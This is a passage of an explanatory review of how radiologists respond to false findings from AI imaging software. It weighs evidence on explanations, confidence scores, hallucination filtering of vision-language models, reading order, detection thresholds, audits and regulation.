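However, explanations improved accuracy in one experiment. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with an AI that either explained its results or did not. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, their specificity must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without, so the explanations prevented roughly 9 false positives per 100 healthy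 images.

This is the best evidence that explanations can reduce false positives, but it does not separate the images the AI falsely flagged from the rest. Radiologists might have rejected more false flags, or trusted the AI more when it correctly found nothing.

Some explanations may also be easier for readers to check than others. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, explanations of individual lesions helped readers find local errors but not errors in the AI's overall classification of the cancer. Readers most trusted explanations that resembled their own clinical reasoning.

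### Trust is a poor measure of protection

Many studies of explanations ask clinicians whether they trust the AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reports that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust. This trust is useful when the AI is right, but it could make a false finding harder to reject.

Clinicians' opinions of advice also don't reliably predict what they do with it. In *Do as AI say*, 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians received the same advice about chest radiographs, labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI advice, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. A label that makes readers sceptical of AI may therefore not protect them from its mistakes.

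Expertise helped somewhat. Each physician received two pieces of wrong advice, and 28% of radiologists rejected both, compared with 17% of the other physicians. Another 28% of radiologists and 42% of the others accepted both. These percentages imply that radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice and the others 38%. (This experiment counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, whereas Prinster and colleagues required the right diagnosis, which partly explains their lower figures.)

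The researchers call physicians who accepted both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible", but the radiologists' results look much like chance. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would reject both and 25% would accept both. Two cases per person are too few to identify the radiologists who most need a safeguard.

Physicians felt less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. The researchers suggest that software could show the AI's confidence, so that a physician who is already unsure can see when the AI's confidence is also low.

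### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 flags scored 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 50 are correct, the score is overconfident.

A raw suspicion score does not necessarily behave like this, even in an excellent model. If a developer halved every score, the model would still rank patients in the same order and have the same AUC, but a flag that used to score 80 would score 40. The ranking can show that one mammogram is more suspicious than another without showing how likely either woman is to have cancer.

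A calibrated score can also become badly wrong when the software moves to a clinic where disease is rarer. Suppose a developer calibrates the score on mammograms from a group in which half the women have cancer, and the software gives a flag a score of 80%. That flag multiplies the odds of cancer by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a screening clinic where 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, the same flag raises the odds from 6:994 to 24:994, a probability of about 2.4%.

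A confidence score that is calibrated overall can also be inaccurate for particular findings. In Kromrey and colleagues' test, radiologists accepted about 97% of the software's flags for fluid around the lung and 30% of its flags for nodules. Suppose similar software was correct at those rates and gave every flag a score of 80%. If 75 of 100 flags were for fluid and 25 for nodules, about 80 would be correct, so the score would be calibrated overall but far too high for nodules.

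Even a score without these faults doesn't identify the false findings. Twenty of the 100 flags scored 80% are still false, and the reader has to check the image to tell which ones.

### What readers do with a confidence score

The "certainty" in Jungmann and colleagues' experiment was the model's raw score for its chosen answer. The radiologists said they reconsidered because of a certainty of 70% to 80% together with a plausible heatmap. They changed about 85 answers across the heatmap and certainty stages. About 25 of these changes correctly withdrew a diagnosis of cancer, and about 18 added a false one.

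The aid therefore slightly reduced false positives overall while causing some new ones. It is unclear how much of either effect came from the certainty score, because the radiologists saw it at the same time as the model's answer. The researchers also did not report whether the scores were calibrated.

Prinster and colleagues gave their sham AI's advice a random confidence score between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The score did not measurably change how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnosis. But when the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was high, whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. These results suggest that stated confidence can affect how people use an explanation, but the experiment included too little wrong advice to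 show whether a high score makes a false finding more persuasive.

A simpler display indicates when to disregard the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that Manisha Bahl's team presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference. The software sorts mammograms into three zones: "rule-in" for positive AI results it classifies as reliable, "rule-out" for negative results it classifies as reliable, and an uncertain zone, where it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

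The study appears to have tested human readers as well as the algorithm, since it compared the new guidance with standard AI and with unassisted interpretation.

| | Unassisted | Standard AI | AI with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Hall also gives the sensitivity with zones as 93%.)

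The large gain was in finding cancers. Specificity and PPV did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence yet that the zones reduce false findings in healthy women. The study may have been too small to detect such an effect, and Bahl called for larger reader studies.

About a third of the unassisted negative results were wrong, so the test must also have contained far more cancer than a clinic would see. Software that estimates reliability from such a test may put too many false flags in the rule-in zone when used for screening.

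The effect of a false finding could depend on its zone. Radiologists might learn to disregard a weak flag in the uncertain zone, which would also prevent it from reassuring them, as low scores may have done in Taib and colleagues' experiment. But a false flag in the rule-in zone would be presented as reliable. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to count needless recalls separately in each zone.

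### Suppressing inconsistent answers

Vision-language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but Wang and Li found that these statements were a poor guide to accuracy. Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and withhold the answers if they disagree. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested this method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*.

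They asked each question about an image 15 times, using a setting that makes answers vary. The model then grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" would count as one answer. The researchers measured disagreement with this formula:

discrete semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₁₀(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and Σ means adding the results for all groups. The researchers tried withholding answers with entropy above 0.6 and, more strictly, above 0.3.

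| How the 15 answers divide | Entropy | Limit of 0.6 | Limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | Shown | Shown |
| 10 and 5 | 0.28 | Shown | Shown |
| 5, 5 and 5 | 0.48 | Shown | Withheld |
| All different | 1.18 | Withheld | Withheld |

The second row shows a weakness for yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, the entropy cannot exceed about 0.30, however uncertain the model is. If nine of a model's answers report a pneumothorax in a chest image and six report none, the entropy is 0.29, and the answer passes even the strict limit. A hospital would need a lower limit for such questions.

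On 706 questions, the strict limit raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the model then answered only 334 of them. Much of the improvement came from withholding answers to harder questions. In the larger of the two test sets, three quarters of the questions asked about the type of scan, the direction of the image or the organ it showed. The filter kept most of the answers to these questions but withheld 114 of 125 answers about abnormalities, which the model usually got wrong. Accuracy on this set rose from 59% to 79%, and the change in the mix of questions would by itself have raised it to about 73%.

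Questions about abnormalities are the ones that matter for false findings. The percentages for GPT-4.1 imply these counts under the strict limit:

| Answers about abnormalities | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 3 | 28 |
| Withheld | 13 | 81 |

The answers that passed the filter were right 10% of the time, and the withheld ones 14%. Consistency was therefore no sign of accuracy on these questions. (The wrong answers may include missed abnormalities and wrong diagnoses as well as invented findings.)

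The method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, because it measures only how much the answers differ. If a model reports fluid around a healthy lung in all 15 answers, the entropy is zero, as it would be if the fluid were real, and asking 100 times would not change that. LLaVA-NeXT, which apparently answered "yes" to every question about whether a finding was present in Wang and Li's test, would also have an entropy of zero.

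Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that in safety-critical use, a radiologist should verify the output before anyone acts on it. They also suggest comparing the answers of different models, which could expose an error that only one model makes but would miss an error they share. Several of the models that Wang and Li tested tended to report the same common findings on radiographs that did not show them.

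The filter could still reduce harm by leaving fewer errors for readers to accept. It cut GPT-4.1's wrong answers about abnormalities from 109 to 28. A radiologist who believed all 28 would accept about as many errors as one who saw the original 109 and believed a quarter of them, or about 27. But the filter let through answers to only 31 of 125 questions, and only three of those answers were right. Wienholt and colleagues did not show the filtered answers to radiologists, and they note that selective answering might make readers rely too much on the answers that remain.

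## Workflow safeguards: order of reading, thresholds and training

A hospital can decide when radiologists see the AI's result, how readily the software flags a finding, and who checks the decision. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. Experiments only partly support this advice.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI

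Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of reading with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

The AI was a real model that the radiologists' employer was considering using. It flagged any finding with a confidence of at least 60%, and about half of its flags were false according to the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists.

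| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI flags accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 9% |
| False AI findings accepted | 41% | 36% |

(The last row covers only the kinds of finding on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the reference standard is most reliable for those.)

Radiologists who answered first accepted fewer false AI findings, but the difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that they agreed less with the AI overall is somewhat stronger (p = 0.04 for all answers and 0.07 for flags). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, so two-sided tests would give values about twice as large.

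Answering before seeing the AI's results did not reduce false positives overall. When the AI correctly left a finding unflagged, radiologists who answered first wrongly reported it in 6% of readings, compared with 4% for those who saw the results at once. The AI correctly left about 94% of absent findings unflagged, so the small benefit of seeing its results at once applied to far more readings than the harm from false flags did.

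The experiment also shows how much a flag can matter in itself. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings to which it gave a confidence of 55% to 59%, just below the cutoff for a flag, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. Some increase makes sense because the AI was slightly more confident about the flagged findings. But the increase was nearly twice as large among radiologists who saw the flag from the start, although all the radiologists could eventually see the confidence score as well.

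Both groups spent about 190 seconds on an average image, so answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists. Those who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance. The radiologists had only one view of each dog and no medical history, and their answers did not affect any animal's treatment.

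### Why a recorded answer does not prevent switching

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They had disagreed with the AI about roughly 1,230 findings and kept their own answer for about 95% of them. This protected them from many false flags but also led them to ignore many correct ones.

Other readers change their minds much more often. In the Milan mammography experiment, wrong advice swayed radiologists in about a third of readings, whether or not they had recorded a rating first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses after reading a language model's output. A separate group that had the output from the start did about as well.

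If radiologists record an answer before seeing the AI's, a hospital can count how often they switch and whether the switches are right, which it cannot learn from final reports alone. Radiologists can still switch, and whether they do probably depends on how much they trust the software and how much effort a revision takes. To revise an answer, readers in the study by Fogliato and colleagues had to reopen a list of 33 findings, while those in Milan had one category to reconsider.

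The reader's first answer is also less valuable if it is careless. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow's team, in which people searched less of the image when they knew CAD marks would follow. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed.

The same paper reports two experiments in which Melina Kunar asked students with no medical training to look for cancers pasted into normal mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer, and a quarter of the cancer-free images had a false mark. In one experiment, 20 students saw the marks either immediately or after giving a first answer. False marks produced about as many false alarms either way (p = 0.64), but answering first reduced missed cancers from 29% to 21%, mainly on images where the mark was in the wrong place.

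Students averaged 1.3 seconds on their first answer and 0.5 seconds on the second, so they hardly re-examined the image. Radiologists would presumably take more care, but the result suggests that two answers don't necessarily mean two thorough readings.

### Marks shown only on request

Software can also hide its marks until the reader asks about a particular place. The reader then does not see false marks on tissue they never suspected, but the software can no longer alert them to a cancer they have overlooked.

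In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), Hupse, Samulski and colleagues compared marks shown on request with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms, 80 of them with cancer. At false-positive rates between 0 and 20%, readers located an average of 57% of the cancers without the software and 62% with marks on request. Ordinary marks did not improve on the result without the software.

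AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* explains that readers saw fewer false marks because they clicked on only a few places. They also saw a suspicion score for each place they clicked, which the ordinary marks did not have, so the score may have caused some of the improvement. In Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, Hupse's team suggests that screening could find cancers earlier this way without more needless recalls. The team's measure combines cancers found with false alarms, so it doesn't show what readers did when the software gave normal tissue a high score.

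An earlier experiment, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), found a larger gain. Average sensitivity at false-positive rates below 10% rose from 25.1% to 34.8% when readers could request the computer's marks, and reading took about 85 seconds per case with or without them.

In Kunar's other experiment, students who could choose whether to see the marks did so for only 34% of the images. They made fewer false alarms than when marks appeared automatically (17% compared with 30%) but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%).

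Most of the protection seems to have come from students not seeing the false marks. When they asked to see a mark and it was false, they made more false alarms than with automatic marks. They may have asked mainly about images that already worried them, so that a false mark seemed to confirm the worry. In a hospital, this design would therefore probably work best against false findings that the radiologist would never have considered, and worst against those that match the radiologist's own doubts.

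### What a lower threshold adds

The number of false flags depends heavily on the score at which the software or hospital starts to call a result positive. Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and their colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran Transpara, the software from the MASAI trial, on 26,693 digital mammograms from 2010 to 2019. Transpara sorted them into low, intermediate and elevated risk (*AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates*, Imaging Technology News, 2025). A state cancer registry showed which women were diagnosed within a year.

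The table combines the rates in AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* with the counts of false flags in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2025). The numbers of cancers are estimates based on the published percentages, which imply that about 168 of the mammograms came from women with cancer.

| Results counted as positive | Sensitivity | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | False flags |
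|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 88.6% | 7.2% | 149 | about 1,770 |
| AI, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 14.0% | 125 | 3,625 |
| AI, intermediate or elevated risk | 94.0% | 41.8% | 158 | 10,990 |

Counting intermediate results as positive adds 33 cancers and 7,365 false flags:

false flags per added cancer = 7,365 / 33 = about 220

For elevated results, the software produced about 29 false flags per cancer. The AI's "recall rate" is the share of mammograms it called positive. No radiologist saw these flags, so the study does not show how many women a radiologist using the software would have recalled.

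Without AI, radiologists missed about 19 of the 168 cancers, so the extra flags from intermediate results could help them find at most about 19 of the 33. Even then, there would be nearly 400 false flags for each additional cancer. If radiologists missed these 33 at their usual rate of 11.4%, they would have missed only about four, and there would be more than 1,800 false flags for each.

The researchers emphasised the AI's high negative predictive value, which was at least 99.8% at both thresholds. This is less impressive than it sounds because only about 0.6% of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Software that labelled every woman cancer-free would have scored 99.4%.

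### The same label can mean different things

The trade-off can vary even for one product. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied a later version of Transpara in routine use at Johns Hopkins. Among women with no previous breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small metal marker that doctors leave where they took tissue), it rated 3.1% of mammograms as elevated risk. The earlier version had given that rating to 14.0% of all mammograms at UCLA.

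The published counts give these ratios:

| Women | False flags per cancer, elevated risk | False flags per added cancer, intermediate risk |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery or clip | 6 | 90 |
| Previous breast surgery | 17 | 110 |
| Biopsy clip only | 19 | 103 |

The software raised many more false alarms at the elevated level in women with surgical scars or marker clips, which can resemble cancer. The ratios for these two groups are uncertain because each group had only about 20 cancers, but the rise in the false-positive rate from 2.7% to about 6% is well established.

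Most intermediate flags at this hospital did not lead to a recall. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* appears to cover the same women. The recall rate was 12.3% before the hospital adopted the software and 12.8% afterwards, although the software rated 34.9% of mammograms as intermediate risk. Cancer detection went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 women. Neither change was statistically significant.

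This is reassuring about needless recalls, but as with early CAD, the recall rate could have stayed stable because false flags caused some recalls while low-risk results prevented others.

### Who should choose the threshold

The threshold for showing a flag can differ from the threshold for acting on it. Under the decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use, recalling every woman with an intermediate result in the UCLA data would make sense only if missing a cancer were more than 220 times as bad as a needless recall. A second look is a much smaller burden. At 30 seconds each, the 7,365 false flags would take a radiologist about 61 hours to review.

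The value of that time depends on how many false flags radiologists believe. Suppose the flags reveal four cancers that radiologists would have missed. If radiologists accept 1% of the false flags, they recall about 74 healthy women, or 18 for each of these cancers. At 5%, they recall about 368, or 92 for each cancer. A hospital therefore needs to know how its own radiologists respond to flags before it can choose a sensible threshold.

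The manufacturer of Transpara sets the boundaries at scores of 43 and 75 on a scale that ends at 98. A manufacturer knows how its scores performed on its test images, but it has no special authority to decide how many needless recalls one earlier diagnosis is worth. Individual radiologists are not ideal for making that decision either, because fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to recall too many women. The managers of a screening programme are better placed to decide, because they can count both needless recalls and missed cancers, and can ask women, who are harmed by both, how they weigh one against the other.

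The choice of threshold also affects the people who check the AI. Sossavi and colleagues cite two evaluations in which AI replaced one of two human readers. Arbitration cases rose by 38% in one and 11% in the other, though the second programme could have avoided the increase by adjusting its threshold beforehand. A low threshold can use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Knowing that someone will check a decision may also influence the first reader. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes an AI workflow for mammography that adds a step called Safeguard Review. The researchers acknowledged that knowing about this step may have affected how many women the radiologists recalled.

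### When radiologists stop disagreeing

Radiologists' responses to AI software can change a great deal after they start using it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system who interpreted 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the software detected a possible clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

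Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then stabilised. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or become less careful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because their data include the radiologist's and the AI's conclusions but no independent diagnosis.

The answer depends on how many flags were false. If 20 in 100 were false, radiologists who rejected 12 must have accepted at least eight false findings. If only ten were false, they could have rejected all ten and two true findings. The 30 rejections in the first year would then have included at least 20 true clots.

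Radiologists also differed widely from one another even after five years, with some rejecting half of the positive results and others almost none. Neither experience nor attention to the alerts clearly explained the difference. Radiologists who moved the pointer over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive results, while those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI, while the 45% group examined its results critically.

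A hospital that tracked only agreement would treat these two groups as the same. To find accepted false findings, it would need to take a random sample of scans on which the radiologist and the AI both reported a clot, and have specialists reread them without seeing either opinion. Reviewing only disagreements would miss every false flag that the radiologist had believed.

### Training and feedback

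Warnings about AI errors may not be enough, since a video about AI's weaknesses had no significant effect in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment. Kunar recommends teaching people who read mammograms about cognitive biases, but her experiments did not test such training.

Practice with deliberate AI errors could teach radiologists more than a lecture, since they would have to recognise a false finding on an image. Most experiments in this field have instead started with cases the AI got right. Kim and colleagues and Dratsch and colleagues both did this to build trust, and neither had a comparison group that started with errors. A trial of training with deliberate errors would need to include many correct flags, because readers who learned to reject every flag would also do well on the false ones.

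Recording radiologists' first answers would make personal feedback possible. If two radiologists each changed 20 answers from normal to abnormal after an AI flag, and 15 of the first radiologist's changes were right but only three of the second's, the second would have good reason to be more sceptical of AI flags. In screening, where cancer is rare, collecting enough cases for a reliable comparison could take years. Using old cases with known outcomes would be quicker, but radiologists may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

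Local error rates are easier to obtain. A radiologist could learn from Ambinder and colleagues' data that an elevated result means cancer in about one in seven women without surgery or clips, but in only about one in 20 women with either. The manufacturer's guide gives an expected rate of one in six for everyone. A radiologist who applied that rate to a woman with a surgical scar would overestimate her chance of cancer about threefold. Ambinder and colleagues did not test whether giving radiologists the local figures would change their decisions.

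Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their mind. After a year, the notes would show where the software fails in their department. This advice comes from experience and has not been tested as a safeguard, and the department would still need to match the notes with patients' later outcomes.

### Audits after software updates

A radiologist who has learned how an AI product usually behaves can be misled when that behavior changes. In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser (2026) warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or to the mammography machine. She advises each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

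There is good reason to expect such changes. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined how AI models responded to different settings, including machine version, X-ray exposure and breast compression. These settings affected the performance of both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

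Some hospitals have started to test AI software locally. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* describes a team that tried Transpara on four sets of 200 screening mammograms before introducing it. Hospitals could also use a standard set of test cases, which AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports as a possible model for monitoring software after upgrades.

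Tests on sets of this size can miss changes that matter. If an update raised the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 4%, the software would flag about eight of 200 healthy women instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. The same increase would produce about 310 more false flags over 24,000 screening mammograms. Healthy women's mammograms are plentiful, so a hospital could use several thousand. It could also run the old and new versions on the same images and have a radiologist look at every flag that only the new version produced.

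An audit of this kind measures the software's errors. It is unknown whether it also makes radiologists less likely to accept the false findings that remain, so Clauser's proposal is best treated as sensible advice. The benefit is clearest when an audit leads the hospital to change a threshold or reject an update, because all readers then see fewer false flags.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this until August 2028 at the latest.

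A manufacturer could meet the awareness duty with a warning in the manual or a training video. The results from Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues give little reason to expect this alone to stop radiologists from accepting false findings. The right to override an AI is also of limited use to a radiologist who believes the false finding or fears the legal consequences of dismissing it.

The FDA required radiologists to read the mammogram before seeing the marks from early CAD systems. Recalls still rose in Fenton and colleagues' study, and the students in Kunar's study made no fewer false alarms when they worked in this order. The rule may have prevented a larger increase in recalls, but nobody compared clinics that followed it with clinics that did not.

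The American College of Radiology recommends logging accepted, rejected and overridden AI results, which would supply much of the data for audits and feedback. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar argues that the FDA should keep overseeing safety, but that certifying AI for clinical use requires knowing how it fits into real work. He and his colleagues call for pilot programmes with openly published results. Such pilots could show whether a required order of reading or a training course changes what radiologists do with a false finding, which checking compliance cannot show.
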